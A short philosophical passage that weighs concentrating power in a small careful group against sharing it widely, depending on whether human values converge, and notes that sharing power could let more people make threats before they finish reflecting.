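People who act as if values converge could also either concentrate power or share it. They might let a small group of careful people decide everything, expecting that group to reach the right answer. If values didn't converge, nearly everyone else might lose most of what they cared about. Sharing power would protect them better, and it would sacrifice little if values did converge, since everyone would eventually choose what the small group would have chosen. But it would also give more people the means to make threats before they had finished reflecting.
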